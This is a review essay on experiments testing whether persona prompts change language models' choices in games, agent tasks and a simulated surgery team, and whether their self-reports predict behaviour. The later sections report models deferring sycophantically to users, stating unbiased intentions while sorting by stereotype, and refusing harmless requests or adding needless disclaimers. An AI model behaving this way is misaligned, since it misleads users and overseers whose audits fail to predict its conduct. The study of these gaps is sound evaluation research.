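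In the dictator game there is no opponent to worry about, since one player simply decides how to divide the money. Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, asked a model to divide $100 between itself and a coworker. They wrote two opposed personas for each trait, and produced the grades in between by combining the model's output under both:

P′ = softmax(P_A + λ(P_A − P_B)).

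P_A and P_B are the model's scores for each possible next word under the high and low personas, and softmax turns the result into probabilities. Raising λ strengthens whatever the high persona makes more likely than the low one does. The amount given away correlated at 0.74 with the setting for honesty-humility (sincerity, fairness and lack of greed), 0.49 with the setting for agreeableness and −0.03 with the setting for emotionality. The correlations follow the same order in people.

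The null result for emotionality works as a control. If any strong persona disturbed the model enough to change its choices, the emotional one should have done so too. But the method exaggerates the difference between the two prompts, with λ running from −30 to 30. The correlations therefore show whether each trait raises or lowers the payout, but not how far an ordinary persona prompt would move it.

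Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence of the size of the effect in *When artificial minds negotiate*. They tested 17 open models with five personas of increasing selfishness, based on the "Dark Factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at others' expense. The proposer could split €40 equally or keep €32. The share of equal offers fell from 91% with the least selfish persona to 17% with the most selfish. Among people, it fell from 90% for those with the lowest Dark Factor scores to 34% for those with the highest. All 17 models moved in the same direction, although in some the effect was tiny.

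GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which the team tested on a smaller scale, switched abruptly, always offering an equal split at the first two levels and never at the other three. The third persona balances its own interests with those of others, so one might expect it to make a mix of offers. Newer models don't seem any better at playing a moderate persona.

When the same 17 models had to accept or reject a €32/€8 split, the persona had much less influence. Acceptance rose from 69% at the lowest level of selfishness to 92% in the middle, then fell to 75% at the highest. The models' stated reasons changed steadily, with less talk of fairness and more of gain as selfishness rose. This is the kind of mismatch skeptics describe. However, personas at both extremes have a reason to reject the offer, one out of principle and the other out of spite, so the effect may be weak partly because the persona doesn't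 imply a clear answer in this game.

The weakest effects come from *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026). Four small models played a conversational version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in Portuguese, as 20 characters with short biographies, such as a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit and a student who forgives easily. The opponent was GPT-4.1 mini with a fixed prompt. Over 160 sessions of 15 rounds each, both sides chose to split in about 74% of rounds. Self-interested and analytical characters stole somewhat more often, but mutual splitting was the most common outcome in every group.

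The results depended heavily on the model. Two of the four, phi4 and Ministral, cooperated in most sessions whatever the character, which suggests that a persona can fail to overcome a model's tendency to cooperate. The differences between character groups are suggestive at best, because there were only two sessions on average per character and model, and only two characters in the analytical group.

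Across these experiments, traits that concern how one treats other people have the largest effects. The same pattern appears in teamwork. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), a disagreeable persona raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate of disagreement with teammates from 2% to 51%, while personas built on conscientiousness and openness caused no such disruption. These traits surely stand out partly because the player's choice in most of the games is whether to be nice or nasty. Extraversion has little bearing on that choice, but in a simulation where agents could also move around, *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) found that more extraverted agents traveled farther (a correlation of 0.58).

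### Is a persona a disguised instruction?

A skeptic can accept all these numbers and still object that they don't show anything like a personality. A prompt that describes someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests nearly tells the model which split to propose. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), an early example, two players told to care about fairness cooperated in nearly 100% of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and two told to be selfish did so in less than 10%. Those prompts are almost instructions to cooperate or defect. In the Milgram story, the model only narrates what a character does.

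The point about storytelling applies to the Milgram results but not to most of the games, where the model chooses its own move. Zakazov and colleagues also compared four personas addressed to the model as "you" with one about "a person" in the Ultimatum Game. The trends were the same, but with the third-person wording, GPT-4o-mini accepted only offers above $2.

Models' training data also includes descriptions of famous experiments, which can affect their choices. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B without a persona conformed to a wrong majority only when the prompt named Asch's experiment. Recognizing the experiment may well have affected the overall level of obedience in the Milgram story, but it can't by itself explain why the kind and cruel Teachers behaved differently, since both were in the same story.

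The objection that personas are disguised instructions is harder to answer. It fits some personas very well, including the least selfish one in the Dark Factor study, whose description includes "You prioritize fairness and cooperation over personal gain". It fits a bare agreeableness score of 1 less well, because the model has to work out what a disagreeable player would do. It fits the openness result badly, because being open-minded doesn't imply turning down money, and the researchers who wrote the prompt expected the reverse.

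A better test is whether the same persona leads to opposite moves when the payoffs change. The Centipede Game can be used for this. Two players take turns deciding whether to take 75% of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. In one version, passing on the sixth and last turn leaves both with nothing. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, profiles of how much weight real people had put on others' payoffs in an earlier task. Each prompt listed one person's six choices, a score and a label, and included the instruction that the model "must act accordingly".

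The more a profile favored others, the less often the models took the pot, except on the last turn of this version. On that turn, models with more generous profiles took it slightly more often, because passing would hurt both players. The difference was small, since models with nearly every profile took the pot at that point, but it suggests that they applied the profile to the payoffs rather than translating "prosocial" into "pass". Similarly, the fair players in the 2023 experiment cooperated slightly less than the selfish players did after an opponent had defected, so they hadn't simply read "fair" as an order to cooperate.

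Even where the objection is right, and a model proposes a selfish split because its persona amounts to an order to be selfish, the persona has still changed the model's choice. The objection is about why the choice changed, and it is incompatible with the claim that personas change only what models say about themselves. The explanation may hardly matter to someone who wants a generous negotiator and tests the model on the negotiations it will conduct.

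The difference between a disposition and an instruction matters a great deal when the model meets a situation that nobody tested. A generous person is generous even in situations that nobody described to them, but an instruction covers only the situations where the model can infer what it implies. A disposition would therefore show up as related choices across different tasks, which experiments with one or two games can't establish. Saponara and colleagues don't claim to have shown this. Without a profile, their models' answers to the task about others' payoffs changed with the order of the options and, on average, didn't predict how the models played the Centipede Game. The researchers conclude that profiles can be useful even if models have no stable preferences of their own.

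The Dark Factor experiment shows how much a persona's effect can depend on spelling out what the trait implies for the choice. Ferraz and colleagues rewrote the personas for five models to mention the payoffs, for example by adding that €8 is better than €0. For proposers, the average correlation between selfishness and equal offers went from −0.57 to −0.70, so the description of a selfish person had already accounted for most of the effect. For responders, the correlation between selfishness and acceptance went from −0.29 to 0.46, so the more selfish personas went from being somewhat less likely to accept the €8 to being more likely to accept it.

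## The case that wording and situation decide the effect

In the Dark Factor experiment, a few added words about payoffs reversed the effect of selfish personas on responders. A third view is that the effects of personas generally depend on such details. A persona would then change what a model does when its wording corresponds to the available actions and the situation lets the model act on it. Otherwise, the model would do what the task itself suggests. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that an agent's role, style and conversation can amplify, weaken or transform a prompted trait.

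This view fits most of the results so far. In the dictator game, "selfish" nearly specifies how to divide the money, whereas "disciplined" doesn't specify a number of cards in the card task from *The Personality Illusion*. But this explanation is easy to abuse, because one can blame any null result on the wording or the situation afterward. Better evidence comes from experiments that change only the wording or only the situation.

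### The same decisions in three stories

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) varied the situation in *The Story Shapes the Agent*. They built three text games in which an agent investigates a disease outbreak on an island, a fault in a company's computers, or the theft of a diamond from a mansion. Apart from the story, the games are nearly identical. Each has four stages in a fixed order, six locations, a turn limit and four kinds of action: reading a document, talking to a character, running a test and moving. The agent can use each source only once per stage, and it carries only its last answer into the next stage.

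Each of the ten personas described a learning style, such as careful reading or a preference for conversation, in about 80 words. The descriptions stayed the same in every story. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120B each played every combination of persona and story 21 times, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

For each kind of action, the researchers then calculated

η² = variation between group averages / total variation,

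once with the sessions grouped by story and once with them grouped by persona. For reading, talking and testing, the story's η² was 5 to 31 times as large as the persona's. The one exception among the four actions was moving in Llama, where persona explained slightly more (0.25 against 0.21). GPT-4o, for example, spent 29% of its actions talking in the disease game but only 6% in the computer game, where 58% of its actions were reading.

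Wang and colleagues call these habits narrative priors and trace them to stereotypes in the models' training text, in which medical staff consult, technicians read documentation and detectives examine evidence. The verbs on the menu don't seem to cause the habits, since talking rose from 31% to 52% of GPT-4o's actions in the disease game when the researchers replaced the verbs with codes such as "ACTION_ALPHA".

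The habits weren't reliably useful either. Reading more in the computer game correlated with success (about 0.34), but talking more in the disease game correlated negatively with success in GPT-4o (−0.29) and weakly positively in Llama (0.18). These correlations don't show that talking caused the failures, since an agent that is already struggling may ask more questions.

Personas can have a large effect despite the ratio of 5 to 31. Within a single story, persona explained up to 64% of the variation, and in the disease game Llama's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. The ratio also depends on what the researchers chose to compare. The personas were ten learning styles of a willing investigator, which are fairly similar, while stories such as an island outbreak and a computer fault differ more.

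### Which personas carried over

If the story shifts every agent's behavior, a persona may still make an agent stand out in the same way each time. To test this, the researchers took 16 measures of behavior and calculated

z = (b − μ) / σ,

where b is the persona's average on a measure, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for that story. They then correlated each persona's 16 values of z between pairs of stories. An average correlation of 1 would mean that the persona stands out in exactly the same way in all three.

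The persona that prefers conversation did best, averaging 0.44 across the models, and a "big-picture" persona did worst, at −0.13. In random shuffles of the persona labels, only 5% of scores exceeded 0.33. With the actual labels, at least five of the ten personas scored above 0.33 in Llama, but only one in gpt-oss-120B and none in GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to behavioral anchors, which are measures on which a persona deviates in the same direction in every story. The number of anchors accounts for 65% of the variation in consistency. But this explanation is close to circular, because the number of anchors and the consistency score both measure how similar the deviations are.

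A more informative experiment rewrote personas with fewer action words. The original persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", while the rewritten one "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". In GPT-4o, the rewriting cut the consistency score by 95%, from 0.22 to 0.01, but the original score was already within the range of chance. The new text is also so obscure that the loss of clarity may have mattered as much as the loss of action words. And the rewritten persona still talked more than average in all three stories, though the difference from average was less than half that of the original.

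The score for a second persona, whose goal is to examine every source once, fell from 0.86 to 0.37 after a similar rewrite. This persona had scored about zero with GPT-4o in the main experiment, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

The number of action words in a persona also predicted consistency less well than the researchers' theory might suggest. A "quick, intuitive" persona contained none of the words on their list but had the second-highest consistency. The persona that examines everything contained four and ranked ninth, probably because its words apply to every available action and so favor none.

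### Attitudes and intentions toward risk

A persona can also match a task without mentioning it. Unlike *The Story Shapes the Agent*, which put the same personas in different stories, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* changed the persona and kept the task the same. In each of 120 rounds, an agent chose one of nine locations on a line leading toward a predator. It earned x² points for choosing location x, from 1 to 81, and lost 10 points if attacked. The agent had to learn from experience how likely an attack was at each location.

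The researchers wrote eight personas, most of them combining an attitude toward risk with an intention, as the Theory of Planned Behavior suggests. None mentioned locations or predators. They gave each persona to 50 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B, 400 in all, and estimated each agent's θ from its choices. In their model, an agent values a location at

V × r^θ − (1 − V) × 10^θ,

where r is the reward and V is the agent's estimate of the chance that no attack will come. At θ = 1, the agent cares only about average points. Lower values make large rewards count for less, and at θ = 0 only the chance of safety matters.

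| Persona, in brief | Average θ |
|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise; intends to take the safe option | 0.00 |
| Risk-taking is unwise; leans toward the safer option | 0.00 |
| The highest average payoff is best; weighs gain and loss evenly | 0.33 |
| Takes the bolder option only when it pays off on balance | 0.57 |
| Weighs risk and safety about equally | 0.70 |
| Risk-taking is worthwhile; leans toward the bolder option | 1.40 |
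| Moderate risks are worthwhile; leans toward the bolder option | 1.43 |
| Confident about risk; intends to take the bold option | 1.46 |

People who did the same task averaged 0.74. The personas clearly changed behavior, but the change was abrupt rather than gradual. Agents with either of the two most cautious personas stayed at location 1 in every round, so they never found out how safe the other locations were. Agents with the three boldest personas behaved almost identically.

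The third persona changed the agents' behavior a lot, but in the opposite direction to its stated aim. An agent that sought the highest average payoff would have a θ of 1, but agents with this persona were so cautious that the researchers used it as their "averse" profile in the main experiment. When playing alone there, these agents earned 7.7 points per round, compared with 11.6 for agents without a persona and 14.7 for agents that leaned toward the bolder option.

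Stating an intention doesn't seem to have been necessary. In the team's smaller comparison of wordings, with ten agents per wording, plain risk labels produced almost the same range of θ as the attitude-and-intention personas, and only the general personality statements did worse. At least for this one model, the important thing seems to be that the persona concerns risk, because "safe" and "bold" map easily onto a line from safety to danger.

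### A chair with traits but no rules

Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, tested wording and meaning separately by writing each persona twice, once as rules of conduct and once as personality traits. They simulated a spine surgery department of seven agents, which discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The case reports and risk assessments stayed the same in every run, and only the prompts for the chair, who made the final decision, and the chair's deputy changed. The chair was autocratic, avoidant or consultative, or had no persona.

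Under the rules, the autocratic chair had to decide quickly and brush off objections, and the avoidant chair had to look for more evidence and shift the decision onto the family. The trait versions described only motives and temperament, such as a fear of complaints. The researchers banned words such as "surgery", "test", "family" and "wait" from these descriptions.

| Persona | What the chair did | No persona | Rules | Traits only |
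|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic | Decided to operate now | 57% | 93% | 77.5% |
| Autocratic | Left warning signs unaddressed | 50% | 72% | 50% |
| Autocratic | Included a fallback plan | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant | Decided to operate now | 57% | 2% | 15% |
| Avoidant | Number of tests ordered | 2.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Avoidant | Involved the family in the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

The autocratic traits raised the rate of operating now by about 21 percentage points, which is 57% of the roughly 37-point increase from the autocratic rules. The avoidant traits had 76% of the effect of the avoidant rules. Neither version of the consultative persona detectably changed this rate. Nearly every run still included surgery in the plan, so the personas mostly changed when to operate.

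Results for the other components were less consistent. Traits alone made the avoidant chair delay, order more tests and act on more warning signs, though the evidence for the last effect is weaker. They didn't make the autocratic chair ignore warning signs or drop its fallback plan, although it was described as inclined to stop weighing evidence once it had formed a view. They also didn't make the avoidant chair pass the decision to the family, although it was described as "drawn to spreading that weight across as many people as possible".

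Bai and colleagues point out that all three missing behaviors would break a norm of medical practice, and suggest that alignment training may suppress them. But the rules also named these behaviors explicitly, which may be why they appeared only under the rules. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The study also gives some support to the idea that a persona affects behavior only when the situation leaves the model some choice. The program gave the chair a list of the warning signs relevant to the decision, and chairs acted on most of them whatever their persona. The autocratic rules had a clearer effect when the researchers also counted warning signs that appeared only in the discussion.

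Personas should also have the largest effect on borderline cases. The autocratic rules raised the rate of operating now by 44 percentage points in borderline cases and 28 in clear ones. But the rate in clear cases started at 67%, which left less room for an increase. The avoidant rules had their largest effect in the clear cases, where they cut the rate to zero. With only six cases in each group, the prediction remains largely untested.

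### Prose, bullet points and tables

Wording can matter even when the meaning stays the same. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who aims to maximize its payoff, written either as prose or as a bullet list. Over 30 games per format, GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the prose. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) cite this result in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, in a checklist that warns researchers that a persona's format can change cooperation rates.

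The gap was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. These results come from one persona, so they don't show that formatting has such a large effect on personas in general.

The two agents' reactions to each other may have widened the gap, but they can't explain all of it. Ye and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 play against an opponent that always cooperates, where cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 5. Agents whose persona was written as a table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents whose persona was written in prose. That is the largest possible difference, so the prose agents must have cooperated in almost every round and the table agents in almost none.

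The simpler version of the conditional view has trouble explaining this result, because the persona's meaning, the actions and the payoffs were all the same. One possible reason for the result is that the persona doesn't determine the choice. A player who wants the most points over ten rounds can try to build cooperation or defect from the start, and something as trivial as layout might decide between them.

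The experiment by Michailidis and colleagues fits the view better. They built personas from a US election survey, placed them as agents in a simulated social network and removed their political statements one layer at a time. Removing the lists of people and groups that each agent loves or hates narrowed the gap between its ratings of the two parties but didn't change whom it followed. That changed substantially only when the researchers also removed the statement of party membership. The lists alone might still affect whom the agents follow, since the agents kept their party label when the lists were removed.

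### Is anything left of personality?

The evidence suggests that personas can change decisions without naming an action, so "personality" is more than a roundabout word for an instruction. The prompts for the chairs with only traits didn't mention surgery or tests, yet these chairs' decisions changed more than half as much as those of the chairs with rules. To delay an operation, a model given only a fear of complaints has to infer what a fearful doctor would do. The avoidant traits also produced several related behaviors at once, which is closer to a disposition than a single changed choice would be.

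The effect of explicit instructions also depends on the situation. Wang and colleagues ordered GPT-4o to spend at least 60% of its actions on reading, talking or testing. The order worked in eight of nine combinations of story and action, but the share of the required action still varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories. In the clinical experiment, the rules told the avoidant chair to prefer treatment without surgery, but it chose such treatment in only 3% of runs. We therefore can't tell whether a persona is a personality or an instruction from the fact that it works in one setting and fails in another.

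A defender of personas can add that people also show their traits only in the right situations, since even bold drivers stop at a red light. In Whole Trait Theory, a trait is the distribution of a person's behavior around a typical level, so variation is part of the trait. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) cites a study of Reddit posts in which 72% to 74% of the variation in trait expression was within people rather than between them, although that share includes measurement noise.

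*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) applies this theory to language models by giving agents the same Big Five prompts in four kinds of conversation. In a cooperative task about saving artworks from a fire, highly extraverted agents reached agreement in 80% of cases and introverted ones in 40%. In an angry dispute over a refund, the figures were 10% and 20%. The researchers interpret such changes as human-like adaptation. But the rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests only about ten conversations per condition, and there were no human conversations for comparison. Without a prediction about which trait should matter in which situation, almost any change could be interpreted as adaptation.

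The comparison with people is a good reply to anyone who expects a cautious persona to be cautious in every task. It is a weaker defense of the results in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, because changing the story mostly shifted all the personas in the same way. Harry and Feng argue that the variation that matters for reproducing real people is specific to each person, as when one guest gets louder at a party while another gets quieter. A habit of reading more whenever the task involves computers comes from the model rather than from any persona it adopts.

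The reply doesn't cover formatting. People have a reason to behave differently at a party than in an exam, but a strategic player has no reason to stop cooperating when prose is changed to bullet points. Wording and situation do matter, and the conditional view describes the evidence better than a general claim that personas work or that they don't. It is less successful at predicting which wording will work in which model.

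The three views disagree about the questionnaire, the tasks and the depth of the intervention. Broad questions asked in a separate conversation may miss a link between self-report and behavior that more specific questions would reveal. The tasks may be too crude, or too different from those that psychologists have validated with people, to detect what a persona does. A prompt may also be too shallow an intervention, and further training or changes to a model's internal activations might affect behavior that a prompt can't.

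## Whether the gap comes from broad questions asked in a separate conversation

Han and colleagues asked models broad questions about personality in a separate conversation from the tasks. Broad traits predict single acts poorly even in people, and the models, unlike people, couldn't remember their earlier answers. The gap between self-report and behavior might therefore come from how the team measured it. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this possibility in June 2026. The new paper's eight authors include all seven researchers behind *The Personality Illusion*.

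### Questions about one strategy in one task

The new study kept the Big Five Inventory and added a questionnaire based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. In this theory, attitudes, perceived norms and perceived control shape an intention, which leads to the action. *Progress on theory of planned behavior research* (Hagger and Hamilton, 2025) explains that the questions should match the behavior in target, action, context and time. Individual studies have found stronger links with better-matched questions, though no meta-analysis had yet tested this. Under the theory, broad traits should also affect behavior through attitudes and intentions, which is roughly how a persona would have to work.

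For each of four tasks, Kocielnik and colleagues chose two strategies:

- In the card game, the model can avoid losses or seek gains.
- In the moral dilemmas, which test sycophancy, it can judge independently or defer to the user when uncertain.
- In the knowledge questions, which test honesty about confidence, it can report calibrated confidence or keep its confidence stable.
- In the word-sorting test of stereotypes, it can sort without bias or sort quickly and intuitively.

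The model rated 13 statements about one of the two strategies on a scale from 1 to 7. One of them reads "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently in the Columbia Card Task" and then specifies the next 20 rounds. The Big Five item "I see myself as someone who worries a lot" is broader, though it belongs to a trait the researchers expected to matter in the card game.

The tasks resemble those in the earlier study, but the prompt for the card game no longer tells the model to maximize its points. This leaves more room for an attitude toward risk to affect how the model plays.

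### Sessions, runs and correlations

In half of the runs, the model completed the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, so its answers were still in context when it made its choices. In the other half, it did the task in a new conversation. The prompts contained no instruction to be consistent, and the task never mentioned the questionnaire.

To calculate a correlation within one model, the researchers needed runs that differed from each other. For sampling variation, they combined three neutral system prompts, three temperatures and three random seeds to get 27 runs. Separately, they used 30 character personas. They did both with 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

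With the specific questions, the correlation is between how strongly a model endorsed a strategy and how closely its behavior followed that strategy. Each correlation covers both strategies, so sampling variation gives about 54 observations per model. To average across models, the team converted each correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

took a weighted mean and converted the result back. This method gives very strong correlations a lot of influence. Averaging 0.97 and 0 this way gives 0.78, not 0.49.

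### Strong links within one conversation

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same session, answers to the specific questions predicted behavior about as well as intentions do in people. The correlation averaged 0.40 across the honesty, sycophancy and card tasks. *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices* (2015) reports a correlation of 0.45 between people's intentions and what they eat.

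The Big Five scores did not predict the models' behavior on these tasks. Even the best trait for each of these three tasks had an average correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Across all four tasks, only three of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait showed a statistically significant correlation, slightly fewer than expected by chance, and two of those three were in the wrong direction.

The table gives the results for the specific questions, using attitude for honesty and intention for the other tasks.

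| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Separate sessions, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

These averages hide large differences between models. For honesty in a single session, the correlation was 0.97 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.73 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

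The comparison between the questionnaires is also somewhat unfair to the Big Five. The specific questions came in two opposed versions, so both the answers and the behavior could be expected to vary. The Big Five Inventory was the same every time, and with neutral prompts its scores varied mostly by chance. Openness scores from matched runs in the two kinds of session had a correlation of 0.01, so they could hardly predict behavior.

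Personas made openness scores more repeatable, raising their correlation across sessions to 0.61, so unstable answers could no longer explain a weak link between openness and behavior. The link between openness and risk-taking in the same session rose from 0.06 to 0.21, about the size one would expect in people, although the increase may be due to chance. In separate sessions, none of the reported Big Five links with personas was larger than 0.07 in either direction. Broad questions therefore seem to predict behavior poorly here, even when the answers are repeatable.

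### What remains in a fresh conversation

Specific questions mostly didn't work when the task was in a separate session, so broad questions don't fully explain the gap. The link for sycophancy vanished, and the weak link in the card game became weaker, though that drop could be chance. With all tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link. The link for Qwen 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

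Honesty had a higher average correlation, 0.53, but that average depends on three models: Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.86), Qwen 235B (0.95) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.97). Seven of the other eight had correlations of 0.15 or less. So only a few models' attitudes toward reporting confidence predicted how they reported it in another conversation.

This test is arguably harsher than any in research on people. Hagger and Hamilton note that intentions predict behavior better when less time passes between the question and the act, but even months later a person may remember having answered, while a model in a new conversation has no record of its earlier answers. That makes the comparison with people unfair, but the test still matches the situation of a developer who questions a model once and then releases it to users who each start a new conversation.

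### How the questions change the behavior

A link can vanish between sessions because the model describes itself differently or because it behaves differently. For sycophancy, the self-reports were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.59 between matched runs in the two kinds of session. The behavior had a correlation of −0.02. The average levels of behavior make the reason clearer:

| What came before the task | Answers switched to agree with the user | Cards turned over |
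|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh conversation) | 55% | 8.9 |
| Questions about independence, or about avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
| Questions about deferring, or about seeking gains | 43% | 18.9 |
| The Big Five Inventory | 17% | 13.2 |

After 13 questions about independent judgment, the models almost stopped giving in to the user. Kocielnik and colleagues call this priming, meaning that earlier text changes later behavior. Priming explains why a model can look consistent within one conversation without having any lasting tendency. The model picks up a strategy from the questionnaire, follows it for a while, and returns to its previous behavior in the next conversation.

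The effect in the card game was large enough to turn an average gain into an average loss. In the researchers' sample round, each good card earns 15 points, and turning over either of two bad cards wipes out those gains and deducts another 75 points. A player who turns over nine cards, as the models did in a fresh conversation, gains about 32 points on average. A player who turns over nineteen, as the models did after the questions about seeking gains, loses about 18.

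People also respond to being questioned, but much less. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found that asking people whether they intended to do something increased how often they did it by about 0.24 standard deviations. In one study they review, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who later reported exercising from 14% to 26%.

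Priming doesn't explain everything in the table. The models deferred less after questions about deferring to the user than after no questions, although priming might be expected to make them defer more. Perhaps the questionnaire's introduction reduced deference by alerting the models that the user may suggest an answer. That can't explain the drop after the Big Five Inventory, which mentions neither users nor dilemmas. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the questions from that of the model's own answers. Doing so would require a condition in which the researchers replaced the model's answers with ones it hadn't given.

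Whatever the exact cause, an auditor who asked a model about its independence and then tested it in the same conversation would find almost no sycophancy, while users who started a new conversation would encounter it on about half of the dilemmas. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend separate sessions for any test meant to predict how a model will behave in use.

They also compare how far the choice of strategy in the questionnaire moved the self-reports and the behavior:

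R = shift in self-report / shift in behavior,

with both shifts in standard deviations. R was 0.12 for sycophancy, 0.56 for the card game, 2.05 for honesty and 4.07 for stereotyping. The higher the ratio, the stronger the link that remained in separate sessions, whether positive or negative. This fits the idea that links survive when the behavior is hard to prime, but with four tasks, a perfect match in rank order would happen by chance one time in 24.

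### Why stereotyping runs backward

In the word-sorting test, the more strongly a model said it intended to follow a strategy, the less closely its behavior matched that strategy. Changing the session made almost no difference. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the models to people who try hard to suppress a bias and show more of it as a result. They suggest that safety training has taught models to state unbiased intentions without removing the underlying associations. The pattern was strongest in the two Claude models (−0.97 and −0.95) and absent in Qwen 235B and Llama 4 Maverick.

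A simpler explanation is that the models sort the words in the same stereotyped way whatever intentions they have stated. Suppose a model always scores 0.8 for stereotyping on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts as following the intuitive strategy at 0.8 and the unbiased strategy at 0.2. If it rates its intention to be unbiased at 7 and its intention to be intuitive at 4, the higher intention goes with the lower score. The correlation between intention and behavior is then −1, even though the stated intentions had no effect on the behavior.

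Two results in the paper's appendix fit this explanation. The data points form two separate clusters, one for each strategy, instead of a continuous slope. And when the researchers compared the two strategies in matched runs, using the raw stereotyping score, the relationship shrank to a magnitude of 0.16. A real mismatch between words and behavior remains, and it is the most stable one in the study. The models' answers describe an intention to sort without bias, but the models then sort by stereotype.

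The same arithmetic makes some of the positive results less impressive. The models followed the independent strategy fully after questions about independence, but followed the deferring strategy less than half the time after questions about deferring. Any model that also preferred independence would show a strong positive correlation, even if its intention had no influence from one run to the next. In the comparison of matched runs, the link for sycophancy was −0.02. The link for the card game, the weakest of the three positive ones, rose from 0.22 to 0.46 and is the only one this check confirms. The check doesn't work for honesty, because a model can report calibrated confidence and also keep it stable.

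### Thirty characters

Varying the temperature and random seed doesn't give a model a stable identity across conversations, so these differences might be too weak to link what it says in one conversation with what it does in another. If the lack of a stable identity were the problem, putting the same persona in the system prompt of both conversations should restore the link.

The 30 characters came from PersonaHub, a large collection of machine-written descriptions. The characters include a former Olympic discus thrower, a youth pastor who enjoys video games, and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. Temperature and seed stayed fixed, so only the character and the strategy in the questionnaire varied.

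The personas did make self-reports more stable. For the specific questions, the correlation between matched runs from the two kinds of session rose from 0.53 to 0.67 for intentions and from 0.62 to 0.76 for attitudes. The average spread of answers also grew by 12% to 27%, depending on the type of question, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Among the Big Five traits, the spread of openness roughly doubled.

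Personas did not restore the link between what models say about themselves and what they do in any model that had lost it in separate sessions. The correlation for sycophancy rose from −0.07 to 0.09, which is still too close to zero to be useful. For honesty, the correlation fell to 0.38 because the three models with very strong links dropped to between 0.64 and 0.79, while the others barely changed. A regression that gives less weight to extreme correlations found no drop. It would therefore be an exaggeration to say that personas generally weaken the link between what models say about their honesty and how they behave.

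Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that a model with a persona may give a distinctive self-report "without correspondingly distinct behavior". Their main analysis doesn't show this, because it measures whether self-report and behavior vary together across characters, and that correlation can be near zero whether or not personas change behavior. Suppose the discus thrower turns over 20 cards and the bus driver 5, and both call themselves moderately cautious. The personas have changed behavior a great deal, but self-report doesn't predict it. If both turn over nine cards, self-report again predicts nothing, but the personas have had no effect on behavior.

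A figure in the appendix is more informative about the size of the effect. When models with personas played the card game in a fresh conversation, differences between the models accounted for about 80% of the variation in the number of cards. The characters and chance together accounted for at most 20%, so the choice of character mattered far less than the choice of model.

The choice of characters probably made this effect smaller. A computer program selected them so that their descriptions shared as few words as possible, which makes them diverse in vocabulary but not necessarily in their confidence or their attitudes to risk and users. A racing driver might take more risks, but being a youth pastor has no clear bearing on how many cards to turn over. Personas written around the traits in question, such as those in *The Personality Illusion*, are a more direct test of whether a persona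 can change a specific behavior. No experiment has yet combined such personas with specific questions in a separate session and reported each persona's self-reports and behavior.

### Other attempts to ask better questions

Another possible reason for the gap is that questionnaires written for people ask about the wrong things. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The answers formed five consistent factors, including guardedness and verbosity. The models also wrote 2,500 responses to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five factors.

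The correlation between models' self-reports and the ratings of their behavior averaged 0.09. The human raters and a panel of AI judges agreed much better with each other (0.51), so the models' behavior did differ in ways observers could see. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded. The correlation was highest for verbosity (0.40), but with only 25 models even that could be chance. The study makes it hard to attribute the gap to human vocabulary, but its items were still fairly general, and it compares models with each other instead of following one model through different conditions.

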